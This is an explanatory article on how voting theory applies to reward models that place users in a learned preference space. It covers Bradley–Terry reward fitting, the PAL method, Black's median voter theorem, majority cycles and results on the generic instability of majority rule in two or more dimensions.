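# Choosing one response by majority when users are points in a learned preference space: the median voter theorem, the chaos theorems and reward models

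## What does it mean to place users in a learned preference space?

A preference space is a vector space in which people and their options are points, and each person prefers whichever option is closer to their own point. Economists and psychologists had worked out versions of the idea by 1950, and it became a standard tool for studying elections. Since 2024, some researchers have used it to build reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. Here the people are the language model's users, the options are its possible responses, and an algorithm infers all the locations from records of which responses people chose.

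Once users are points, choosing one response for all of them by majority preference becomes a problem in voting theory. Whether it has a solution depends heavily on the number of dimensions. On a line, no rival can beat the median user's favourite, but in two or more dimensions there is almost never a response that no rival can beat.

### One reward for everybody

Developers usually teach a language model what people want through pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it. The developer uses many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number. The developer then trains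 the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Something has to connect the scores to the choices, and in most systems it is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

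The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Only the gap between the two scores matters: a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the usual justification, in which the annotator adds a random disturbance to the value of each response and picks whichever total is larger. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula above comes out exactly. Training then minimises

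$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big)$$

over all recorded comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one the annotator passed over. A term is close to zero when the chosen response already scores well above the other, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the scores are in the wrong order.

Suppose 60 annotators out of 100 prefer $y$ and 40 prefer $y'$. Taken alone, this pair contributes least to the loss when the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Two firm camps of 60 and 40 therefore produce the same gap as 100 annotators who all mildly favour $y$ but each choose $y'$ by mistake 40% of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the effect as disagreement shrinking the margin between two responses, and notes that standard pipelines often discard even this trace of disagreement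 by reducing a split vote to a single majority label before training.

Fitting a single reward means treating disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are imperfect readings of one common truth. That assumption is fair for many tasks, and they grant that the method has worked well where evaluators largely agree, but it is a poor one for contested questions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that traces annotator disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differences in values, including the PRISM study, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries.

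One partial repair gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward gap, a device that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes as common. It lets some people be more erratic than others. But so long as the parameters are positive, everyone still has the same ranking underneath, and two people who consistently want opposite things remain outside the model. (Bradley–Terry training does settle such conflicts somehow, by what turns out to be an old voting rule, which a later section identifies.)

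### Ideal points

The psychologist Clyde Coombs had a different way of handling people who disagree. In his ideal-point model, as Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, recounts it, individuals and options are points in one common space, and a person prefers option A to option B if and only if A is closer to that person's ideal point. Writing $a_i$ for the ideal point of user $i$, and using $y$ for a response and for its location alike, the reward is minus the squared distance:

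$$u_i(y) = -\lVert y - a_i \rVert^2$$

Two users with different ideal points can rank the same responses in opposite orders without either of them making a mistake.

Tversky contrasts attributes such as money, which everyone wants more of, with attributes such as temperature, where most people prefer some intermediate level but differ on which one. The length of an answer, or how much it hedges, is presumably more like temperature. If a user always wants more of some quality, the model can still represent this by placing their ideal point very far away in that direction.

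The model can still include noise. If $u_i$ replaces $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, user $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\lVert y'-a_i\rVert^2 - \lVert y-a_i\rVert^2)$, so choices are close to random when the two responses are about equally far from $a_i$ and nearly certain when one is much closer. The noise now applies to each user's own ranking rather than to a single ranking assumed to be shared by all users. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) uses this combination of distances and noise to model which statements participants in online deliberations will support.

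The common space restricts which rankings can occur. If three responses lie on a left–right line, no user can rank both extremes above the centre, because no point on the line is closer to each end than to the middle. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives a recursion for counting the possible rankings. For three responses on a line, it gives 4 of the 6 orders, and for ten responses in a plane, 916 out of more than 3.6 million. The restriction weakens quickly as dimensions are added. When $d$ dimensions hold no more than $d+1$ responses in general position, every ranking is possible. A learned space with dozens of dimensions therefore doesn't rule out any ranking of a handful of responses.

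### How PAL learns the space

Coombs's model assumes a space in which distance reflects preference. Text embeddings taken straight from a language model probably don't provide one, because they mostly reflect topic and wording. In an example from Blair and colleagues, the embedding of a sentence in favour of legality is closer to that of the same sentence with "illegal" substituted than to that of a paraphrase. So the space has to be learned.

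PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, is a reward-modelling method that does this. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, proposed a version with fixed ideal points under the name Model A; the conference paper, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, renames it PAL-A and keeps the formula. It starts from the vectors with which an existing language model represents the prompt and the response. A learned map $f$, which can be as small as a two-layer network, carries the pair into the preference space. The method also learns $K$ prototype points $p_1,\dots,p_K$, shared by the whole population, and describes each user by a set of weights on them:

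$$a_i = f\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k\Big), \qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}=1$$

$$P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = h\big(\lVert f(y';x)-a_i\rVert^2 - \lVert f(y;x)-a_i\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $h$ is any increasing function that turns a difference into a probability, with $h(0)=\tfrac12$. Choosing the logistic function $\sigma$ gives Bradley–Terry again. (Chen and colleagues call the squared distance itself the reward, so in their notation a lower reward is better. The minus sign used here restores the usual reading.)

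Training begins with random values for the map, the prototypes and the weights. The algorithm draws a batch of comparisons, each labelled with the user who made it, and computes that user's ideal point from the current weights. It measures the distance from the ideal point to both responses, applies a loss to the difference, and adjusts the map, prototypes and weights together to bring chosen responses nearer than rejected ones. This requires the user labels, since without them the data would again be one anonymous pool. Everyone's comparisons help to shape $f$ and the prototypes, while a user's weights depend on that user's answers. For a new user, the map and prototypes stay fixed and the algorithm estimates only $K$ weights. In one experiment with text summaries, 20 comparisons per new user were enough. A later section covers how well ideal-point models fit real preferences more generally.

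All users share one map $f$, so the model treats the same responses as similar for everyone. If $f$ is linear, with matrix $A$, squared distance is $(y-a)^\top A^\top A\,(y-a)$, which stretches the original vectors the same way for every user. Users can differ over how formal an answer should be, but the model has no separate parameter for how much formality matters to each of them. The number of prototypes also limits how far the ideal points can spread. With $K=2$ and a linear map, they all lie on a line segment, and with $K=3$, in a triangle. A nonlinear map can bend these shapes but gives users no more freedom within them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot accurately represent people whose tastes fall outside the region spanned by the prototypes.

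They also describe a second form, PAL-B, which they recommend as the default in practice. It lets a user's vector depend on the prompt and compares that vector with each mapped response by inner product. Because the mapped responses all have length one, ordering them by inner product is equivalent to ordering them by distance from the user's vector or from its negative, depending on the sign convention. Each user therefore still has an ideal point, but it can change with the prompt.

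### Choosing one response

Suppose the space and the users' positions in it have been learned well. For a given prompt, $n$ users have ideal points $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and the feasible responses form a set $Y$ of points in the same space. We want to choose one $y$ in $Y$ for all $n$ users. In practice $Y$ might be a short list of drafts. The classical theorems mostly take $Y$ to be the entire space, which is an idealisation because some points may not correspond to any text a model could write.

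PAL is designed largely to avoid choosing one response for everyone. A developer can score candidate responses with each user's own reward and give each user their highest-scoring one, which seems the obvious approach when a response goes to one person and affects nobody else. But this isn't an option in several ordinary situations. A developer needs a default for users it knows nothing about, and Chen and colleagues suggest starting them at an average of the existing users, which already means choosing one point for many people. A developer may also publish a policy meant to be the same for everyone, such as when the model refuses a request or how it handles questions about abortion. Or a company may release a single set of model weights and never learn who uses them.

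Some designs make the collective choice explicit. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), personalised reward models stand in for jurors, and a voting rule combines their rankings to pick one response. The experiments drew juries from populations meant to represent the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. In seven of nine cases, a jury from a single period picked the same winner under every voting rule tested, but juries from different periods disagreed on most questions. The voting rule hardly matters when jurors are alike, but the choice is harder when a population contains several such groups, and better estimates of each person's ideal point do not resolve this. The statistical survey of RLHF makes the similar point that the main difficulty with heterogeneous feedback is deciding what to estimate.

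### Majorities, cycles and the plane between two responses

Majority rule is the natural first way to choose a response. One response *beats* another if more users prefer it than prefer the other. Users at equal distance from both abstain. This defines the majority relation. A response that beats every other feasible response is called a Condorcet winner, and if one exists, it has a strong claim to be the majority's choice.

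The relation counts users, not noisy comparisons. Suppose two users each pick $y$ over $y'$ 55% of the time, and a third picks $y'$ 95% of the time. Two of the three prefer $y$, so $y$ beats $y'$, but pooled comparisons drawn equally from all three would favour $y$ only about 38% of the time.

A Condorcet winner need not exist. Take three responses in a plane, A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 3), and three users:

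| User | Ideal point | Squared distance to A | to B | to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 10 | 17 | A, B, C |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 17 | 1 | 8 | B, C, A |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 10 | 18 | 1 | C, A, B |

Users 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and users 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever response a developer picks, two of the three users would prefer the same alternative. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each user's ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits its discovery to Condorcet, in 1785.

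Geometry gives a quick way to see who wins any single contest. User $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ when $\lVert y-a_i\rVert^2 < \lVert y'-a_i\rVert^2$. Expanding both sides cancels the term $\lVert a_i\rVert^2$ and leaves

$$(y-y')\cdot\Big(a_i - \frac{y+y'}{2}\Big) > 0$$

This means that $a_i$ lies on $y$'s side of the hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that passes through the midpoint between the two responses and is perpendicular to the line joining them. Users on $y$'s side vote for $y$, users on the other side vote for $y'$, and users exactly on the hyperplane are indifferent. A user's distance from the hyperplane does not affect the count.

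In the example, the divide between A and B is the vertical line through (2, 0), with users 1 and 3 to its left and user 2 to its right. Drawing the divide for every pair of responses cuts the space into cells, and Jamieson and Nowak observe that each cell corresponds to one ranking. The three users are in different cells. If the users and responses were placed on a line instead, the response between the other two could never be anyone's last choice. In the table each response is someone's last choice, so no arrangement on a line could reproduce these rankings.

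## Why does one dimension guarantee a majority winner?

No rival on a line can beat the median user's favourite. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948 in a paper on how committees reach decisions, and political scientists now call it the median voter theorem.

Suppose five users differ only in how detailed they want an answer to be, with ideal lengths of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 900 words. The median user wants 200. The users at 50, 100 and 200 all prefer 200 words to 300, so 300 loses by three votes to two, and the same three users would reject any other length above 200. The users at 200, 400 and 900 would reject anything shorter, such as 150 words. The average of the five ideals, 330 words, also loses to 200. If the last user wanted 5,000 words rather than 900, the average would rise to 1,150, but the median would still be 200.

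### The theorem and its proof

Black assumed only that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that they fall steadily on both sides of a favourite point. If $y$ lies between a user's ideal point $a_i$ and another response $y'$, the user prefers $y$ to $y'$. Users can rank responses on opposite sides of the peak in either order, regardless of distance, so someone whose ideal is 200 words may prefer 50 words to 250. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the equivalent condition that no user has a "valley", meaning three responses in order along the line where the user ranks both outer ones above the middle one.

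As the previous section showed, preferences based on distance are single-peaked, but so are many others. Ten responses on a line allow at most 46 different rankings by distance. Single-peakedness allows $2^{9}$, or 512, still a tiny fraction of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

Let the number of users $n$ be odd, and let every user have single-peaked preferences along the same line. The users are numbered so that their ideal points satisfy $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n$, and $m = a_{(n+1)/2}$ is the median ideal point.

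**Theorem (Black).** The response at $m$ is a Condorcet winner.

*Proof.* Take any rival $y$ to the right of $m$. Users $1$ to $(n+1)/2$ have ideal points at $m$ or to its left. For each of them $m$ is either the favourite itself or lies between the favourite and $y$, so they all prefer $m$. They number $(n+1)/2$, which is more than half. If $y$ is to the left of $m$, users $(n+1)/2$ to $n$ form a majority by the same argument. ∎

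The median user and everyone to their left form a majority, and so do the median user and everyone to their right. A response on either side of the median user's favorite can't beat it, because the median user and everyone on the opposite side prefer the favorite. The proof doesn't depend on how steeply anyone's preferences fall with distance from their own favorite.

### One ranking for the whole population

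A reward function has to rank all the responses, not just pick a winner, because training compares responses throughout the space. A majority cycle anywhere in the space would make a complete majority ranking impossible. There are no cycles if the number of users is odd, their preferences are single-peaked, and no user ranks two responses equally.

Suppose three responses formed a majority cycle, and let $b$ be the one in the middle of the line. One of the outer responses, $x$, must beat $b$, and the other, $z$, must beat $x$. Any two majorities of the same population share at least one member, so some user prefers $z$ to $x$ and $x$ to $b$. This user's preferences have a valley at $b$, which single-peaked preferences cannot have, so the cycle is impossible. Longer cycles are also impossible because, without ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

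The majority relation is therefore a ranking, and for any finite list of responses a developer can write down scores that reproduce it. When preference depends on distance alone, the scores have a simple source. For two responses $y < y'$, users to the left of the midpoint prefer $y$ and users to the right prefer $y'$. If the median user is to the left of the midpoint, so is everyone further left, and together they are a majority. The same holds on the right. So the majority always agrees with the median user, and

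$$r(y) = -(y-m)^2$$

reproduces every majority verdict, provided no user sits exactly halfway between two responses. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* calls this the representative voter theorem and credits it to Rothstein, in 1991. It can fail for users who are merely single-peaked. The survey has an example with three voters in which the majority ranking is perfectly consistent but belongs to none of them.

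A single reward function can therefore correctly identify the winner of every majority vote between two responses, even when users disagree. It doesn't record the margin of each win. Bradley–Terry training can fail to rank the median user's preferred response first, because it responds to the size of each majority as well as to which response wins.

The argument requires the *users* to be on a straight line, but the responses can be anywhere. In a space of any dimension, the hyperplane between two responses crosses that line at most once, so users on one side of the crossing prefer one response and users on the other side prefer the other. This covers PAL with two prototypes and a linear map, where the majority choice is the response closest to the median user in the full space. With a nonlinear map, the argument can fail because the users may lie on a curve, which a hyperplane can cross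 twice.

### Even numbers and ties

With a sixth user who wants 600 words, the two middle users are the ones who want 200 and 400, and every response from 200 to 400 words long is unbeaten. None is a Condorcet winner, because any two of them tie. For example, a vote between 250 and 350 words splits three to three.

With distance preferences and an even number of users, one response beats another exactly when both middle users prefer it. Two responses that each tie with a third may therefore not tie with each other. For example, a 220-word response and a 170-word response both tie with a 390-word response, but the 220-word response beats the 170-word one by four votes to two. No reward function can match all three results, because the two ties would require all three scores to be equal. The outright wins still never form a cycle, and the reward function of either middle user reproduces them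 all, though it breaks some ties in that user's favour.

Black's own remedy was to let the committee's chair decide, as Vlek (2009) recounts in *Duncan Black*. A more systematic remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Moulin in 1980, adds an imaginary "phantom" voter with fixed preferences to make the total odd again. The phantom can move the result only within the gap between the two middle users, so a phantom at 300 words makes 300 the winner, but one at 1,000 makes 400 the winner.

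In a population of millions that gap is usually negligible, unless users are evenly split. If half want 100 words and half want 900, any two lengths in that range tie in a majority vote.

### Choosing from a short list of drafts

A model rarely has a draft exactly at the median. Suppose it has written three drafts, of 90, 300 and 700 words, for the original five users. If users judge by distance, the 300-word draft wins because it is closest to the median of 200. It beats the 90-word draft by three votes to two and the 700-word draft by four to one.

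When users mind one direction more than the other, the draft closest to the median user's ideal length can lose. Suppose the drafts are 120 and 250 words long, and the median user, whose ideal is 200, dislikes padding enough to prefer 120 even though 250 is closer. The users at 50 and 100 also prefer 120, so it wins. The majority winner is still the median user's favourite among the drafts offered.

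The list of drafts can change which user is the median. With drafts of 120 and 500 words, the user at 200 might rather have too much than too little and pick 500, while the user at 400 might hate anything longer than 400 and pick 120. The 120-word draft then wins with the votes of the users at 50, 100 and 400, even though the original median user, at 200, voted against it. In general, the winner is the median of the users' favourites among the available drafts. If every user prefers whichever draft is closer to their ideal length, the same user is decisive for every list.

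### Two peaks and two axes

A single user whose preferences have a valley, with the middle option ranked last, can be enough to leave no majority winner. Suppose one user ranks a short answer over a medium one over a long one, and a second prefers medium, then long, then short. A third wants a full tutorial or, failing that, one line to copy, and so ranks long first, then short, then medium. Short beats medium, medium beats long, and long beats short, so no answer beats both of the others. In a passage that Vlek quotes, Black wrote that without single-peaked preferences the absence of a winner is "by no means exceptional."

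The rankings follow the same pattern as the cycle in the previous section. No ordering of the answers makes all three rankings single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

*Partial Single-Peakedness* reviews Niemi's 1969 simulations, which drew random rankings of three options. A consistent majority ranking became more likely as the share of single-peaked voters grew, and also as the group grew. However, these results cover only three options, and they give a probability of a consistent ranking rather than a guarantee.

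The less obvious failure occurs when each user's preferences have a single peak, but along different axes. One user may sort answers from terse to detailed and another from casual to formal. The theorem requires all users' preferences to be single-peaked on the same axis.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested for a shared axis with performance metrics as the voters and language models as the candidates. On a set of formal logic questions, accuracy ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5. Speed put Qwen1.5 first and GPT-4 last, and brevity put GPT-3.5 first and Qwen1.5 last. Although each metric is a one-dimensional scale, the three rankings together produce a majority cycle. Of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, 1,426 (about 41%) gave single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects. With only three to six metrics voting each time, this is weak evidence of how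 often people share an axis, but it shows that a shared axis can't be taken for granted even when every voter applies one clear criterion.

Discussion might create a shared axis where none existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that deliberation sometimes moves people's rankings towards single-peakedness. People who prompt a language model separately have no such discussion.

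### From shops to elections

The idea of competition along a line is older than Black's theorem. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling studied two sellers choosing where to locate and argued that they would move close together. In an aside that N. R. Miller reproduces, Hotelling saw the same tendency in the Republican and Democratic parties, which he thought made their platforms as alike as they could. d'Aspremont, Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that the sellers' convergence doesn't follow from his model. The problem was in how the sellers compete on price, which has no counterpart in a vote, so Black's theorem is unaffected.

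Black was interested in committees. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, stresses that Black's result assumes an open agenda, where any member can propose any option at any time, which is how the median option gets proposed. The theorem identifies the winning response but gives no one a reason to generate it, so a developer choosing among a model's drafts can't be sure that response is among them.

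Two years later, Kenneth Arrow proved in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that the problem with cycles was not limited to majority voting. Suppose people may rank three or more options in any order, and a rule combines their rankings into one collective ranking. If the rule responds positively to their preferences and compares any two options using only people's preferences between those two, then it either fixes some comparison regardless of what anyone wants or makes one person a dictator. Arrow concluded that, unless one could compare the strength of different people's preferences, the remaining solution was to restrict the rankings people may have. Single-peakedness is such a restriction, so Black's theorem does not contradict Arrow's.

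In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs applied the one-dimensional model to elections. He assumed that parties choose policies in order to win office. If two such parties compete and voters have single-peaked preferences on one dimension, a party away from the median loses to one at the median, so both have reason to adopt the median position.

### What the median leaves out

Downs also argued for majority rule, in a passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market*. If every voter should have equal weight and a decision can't wait for unanimity, he argued, it is better for more people to tell fewer what to do than the reverse. This argument is reasonable when people have similar amounts at stake, but it doesn't show that the median response is best for the population as a whole.

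Suppose 100 users are choosing a level of detail from 0 to 10, and 51 want 0 while 49 want 10. The Condorcet winner is 0, which is the response 49 users like least. The average of the ideal points is 4.9, and moving there would cut the total squared distance from 4,900 to 2,499. If PAL's squared distances measure satisfaction, the majority's choice produces almost twice as much total dissatisfaction as the average. With plain distances, the median is slightly better, with a total of 490 against about 500 for the average. In general, the median minimises total distance and the mean minimises total squared distance. Which response satisfies people most depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance, which majority votes don't measure.

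A majority vote doesn't measure how strongly users prefer one response to another. If 51 users prefer a terse proof to a detailed one, they might barely notice the difference, while the other 49 are students who can't follow the terse proof at all, and the vote would still be 51 to 49.

The median is often described as a compromise, and it usually looks like one when users are spread along the line. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears like their porridge hot, warm and cold, and the majority settles on warm because one of the bears wants it. In the 51–49 population, nobody wants the middle, so the majority doesn't choose it. If two of the 51 change their minds, the winner jumps from 0 to 10, while the average moves from 4.9 to 5.1.

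## When does a majority winner survive in two or more dimensions?

The three users in the first section had a majority cycle among three particular responses. When every point in the plane is feasible, almost any three users have no majority winner. Let the first coordinate be how detailed an answer is and the second how formal, and put user A's ideal point at (4, 0), user B's at (0, 3) and user C's at (0, 0). Taking the median on each axis separately does not produce a majority winner. The median is 0 on both axes, which gives C's favourite response, P = (0, 0), but P loses to Q = (1.44, 1.92), which loses to R = (1.44, 0), which loses to P.

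| Response | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Q = (1.44, 1.92) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| R = (1.44, 0) | 2.56 | 3.33 | 1.44 |

Q beats P with the votes of A and B, R beats Q with the votes of A and C, and P beats R with the votes of B and C, each by two votes to one.

Q is the point closest to P on the line through A and B, so it is closer than P to both users. Similarly, R is the closest point to Q on the line through A and C, and P is the closest point to R on the line through B and C. Any response off the line through two users loses to the nearest point on that line, so an unbeaten response would have to be on all three lines. If the three users are not in a straight line, these lines have no point in common, so there is no unbeaten response.

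### A median in every direction

Davis, DeGroot and Hinich published a general test in 1972 for users who judge by distance.

**Theorem.** A response $x$ is unbeaten exactly when every hyperplane through $x$ has at least half the ideal points on each side, counting points on the hyperplane towards both sides.

*Proof.* Suppose the condition holds, and take any rival $y$. Draw the hyperplane through $x$ perpendicular to the line from $x$ to $y$. Every user on this hyperplane, or on the side away from $y$, is closer to $x$ than to $y$. They are at least half of all users, so $y$ does not beat $x$.

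Now suppose some hyperplane through $x$ has fewer than half the ideal points on one side. More than half are then strictly on the other side. Let $v$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane that points towards this majority. Moving the response from $x$ to $x+\varepsilon v$ changes user $i$'s squared distance by

$$\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon\, v\cdot(a_i - x)$$

For everyone in the majority, $v\cdot(a_i-x)$ is positive. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the change is negative for all of them, and the new response beats $x$. ∎

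(In an infinite population some members of the majority may be arbitrarily close to the hyperplane, but a small enough step still pleases more than half of all users.)

On a line, the only hyperplane through $x$ is the point $x$ itself, so the condition requires at least half the ideal points to be at $x$ or to its left, and at least half to be at $x$ or to its right. Such a point is a median, and every population on a line has one.

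In a plane, $x$ has to be at the median of the ideal points when they are projected onto an axis, whichever direction the axis points. The medians on two axes already fix both coordinates of $x$, so $x$ is the median in every other direction only by coincidence. P is the median on the detail and formality axes, but not on the axis that points from P towards Q. On that axis C is at 0 and both A and B are at 2.4, so the median is 2.4.

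$x$ is unbeaten when every hyperplane through it is a median hyperplane. With an odd number of users, there is exactly one median hyperplane in each direction, so an unbeaten response exists only if all the median hyperplanes meet at one point (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019, *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*). The sides of the triangle ABC are three median lines that don't meet at one point.

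With an odd number of users, an unbeaten response is also a Condorcet winner. With an even number, it may only tie with some rivals, as on a line. If four users are at the corners of a square, the centre is unbeaten, but a small step towards any side pleases two users and displeases the other two. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2022) proved in *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* that when the number is even, a sole unbeaten response is never a Condorcet winner if it is inside the feasible set, not on its edge, and is the favourite of at most one user. Almost any hyperplane through the response splits the other users as evenly as possible, so one side has exactly half of all the users, and a short step towards that side wins exactly half the votes.

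### Opposed pairs

In 1967, Charles Plott worked out when a population has a majority winner, without assuming that preferences depend on distance. He assumed a finite number of voters whose satisfaction varies smoothly across the space, so that each has a gradient at $x$, the direction in which their satisfaction rises fastest. *Directional and Static Equilibrium in Social Decision Processes* (Matthews, 1978) gives the precise condition. If the number of voters is odd and $x$ is an interior point that is the favourite of exactly one of them, then $x$ is an equilibrium if and only if the others can be divided into pairs whose gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

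Equilibrium here is local, meaning that no small move from $x$ would win a majority. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends this to moves of any size by assuming that preferences are pseudoconcave. Under this assumption, a user prefers another response to $x$ only if their satisfaction starts rising as soon as they move from $x$ straight towards that response. Preferences based on distance meet the assumption, and their gradient at $x$ points straight at the user's ideal point. Two users therefore make a pair when $x is on the straight line between them, even if they are at different distances from $x$.

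Pairs protect $x$ because two people with opposite preferences cancel each other out, as Matthews explains. A rival that is closer than $x$ to one member of the pair is further than $x$ from the other, so it can never gain both votes. The user whose favourite is $x$ then decides the contest.

A count shows why the pairs are also necessary. Take a line through $x$ with $k$ users on one side of $x$ and $m$ on the other, and a hyperplane that contains the line but no users away from it. Let $L$ and $R$ be the numbers of users strictly on the hyperplane's two sides. If the hyperplane tilts slightly one way, the $k$ users join the first side and the $m$ users join the second. If it tilts the other way, they swap. The total is odd and only the user at $x$ remains on the hyperplane, so the two sides must be equal each time:

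$$L + k = R + m, \qquad L + m = R + k$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $k=m$, so on every line through $x$, the users on one side of $x$ can be matched with those on the other. The same argument applies when nobody's ideal point is at $x$.

If several users share the favourite $x$, the others don't have to form pairs. McKelvey and colleagues give an example with five users, two of them at $x$ and the other three around it. To beat $x$, another response needs all three outer votes, but no response is better than $x$ for all three users. They also consider users spread evenly over a disc, plus a bloc that shares one off-centre ideal point. If that point is halfway from the centre to the edge, it is unbeaten once the bloc makes up about 38% of all users.

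A developer could create such a bloc by accident. Chen and colleagues suggest, for PAL, placing every unknown user at the average of the known ones. That average might then be unbeaten only because so many users were placed there.

Users in a continuous population can't be matched in individual pairs, so McKelvey and colleagues compare cones of directions. If the users whose favourite is $x$ have no weight, $x$ is unbeaten exactly when every cone of directions from $x$ contains the same share of gradients as the opposite cone. In a plane this follows from the earlier theorem. Two lines through $x$ cut the plane into four wedges, and each line has half the population on either side, in two neighbouring wedges. A half from one line shares one wedge with a half from the other, so their remaining wedges, which are opposite each other, must contain equal shares. McKelvey and colleagues conclude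 that an equilibrium would be as rare in a continuous population as in a finite one.

### When the feasible set has an edge

These conditions apply to a response with feasible rivals in every direction. In the three-user example, suppose that no response on C's side of the line through A and B is feasible, perhaps because a company requires a minimum combination of detail and formality. P and R are then unavailable, and Q beats every remaining response. B and C prefer Q to any rival on the line towards A, and A and C prefer Q to any rival on the line towards B. A rival beyond the line is worse for everyone than the nearest point on the line, so it also loses to Q.

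Matthews extends Plott's conditions to such edges. Users whose gradients point out of the feasible set don't all need an opponent, because the response can't move in the direction they want. Matthews still finds the remaining pairing restrictive unless the edge comes to a sharp point at $x$, or many users either have $x$ as their favourite or want to move out of the feasible set.

### One user can destroy the winner

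Suppose five users have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −1). The users at (4, 0) and (−2, 0) lie in opposite directions from (0, 0), as do the users at (0, 3) and (0, −1), so (0, 0) is a Condorcet winner. It remains one if the user at (4, 0) moves to (40, 0).

If that user moves to (4, 1) instead, (0, 0) is no longer a majority winner. The response (−0.1, 0.6) is closer to three of the five users, with squared distances of 16.97 against 17, 3.97 against 4, and 5.77 against 9. No other response can replace (0, 0) as the winner. With an odd number of users, an unbeaten response must be a user's ideal point, and the other four ideal points are all corners of the group, where a small step inwards brings the response closer to every other user. A much smaller move off the axis would also have removed the winner, because the paired users would no longer lie on a line through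 (0, 0).

Rubinstein (1979), in *A Note about the "Nowhere Denseness" of Societies Having an Equilibrium*, expressed this fragility topologically by showing that the societies with an unbeaten option form a nowhere dense set. A set is nowhere dense if every region, however small, contains a smaller region that misses the set. Any society with an unbeaten option therefore has another arbitrarily close to it without one, and sufficiently small changes to that second society do not create one. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2003), in *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model*, proved a version that includes infinite populations, measuring the distance between two societies by how much their members' preferences differ on average.

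The result assumes only that preferences are continuous, and Banks and colleagues point out that it holds in any number of dimensions. It holds even on a line. This is compatible with Black's theorem because a small change can introduce a slight valley into someone's preferences, and Black's assumption excludes such valleys. Because the result allows changes like this, it leaves open how rare winners are among users who all judge by distance. A nowhere dense set can also have positive probability, so winners that are rare in this sense need not be improbable.

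Schofield's *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983) showed that, for almost all smooth preferences, no option is unbeaten in two or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, or in three or more if it is even. Tovey's *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model* (2010) gives the same thresholds for preferences based on distance and studies the remaining case, an even number of voters in a plane.

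In that case a winner can survive small changes. Suppose five users are at the corners of a regular pentagon and a sixth is at its centre. Any line through the sixth user has at most three users strictly on either side, and this stays true if all six move slightly. The sixth user's favourite therefore remains unbeaten, though some rivals tie with it.

Such arrangements quickly become improbable as the population grows. Suppose $2m$ users, at least six in all, have ideal points drawn independently from a distribution that gives no weight to any single line. An unbeaten response must then almost certainly be some user's ideal point. The chance that a given user is in one of the two middle positions from left to right is $1/m$. Now rotate a line through that user's point by half a turn. The two ends of the line must meet the other users alternately, since otherwise one side would at some stage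 contain more than half the population. Given the first condition, Tovey shows that the chance of this is at most $m!/m^m$. Adding up over all $2m$ users gives

$$\Pr(\text{an unbeaten response exists}) \le 2m\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{m!}{m^m} = \frac{2\,m!}{m^m}$$

The bound is about 44% for six users, 3% for 12 and less than 0.1% for 20.

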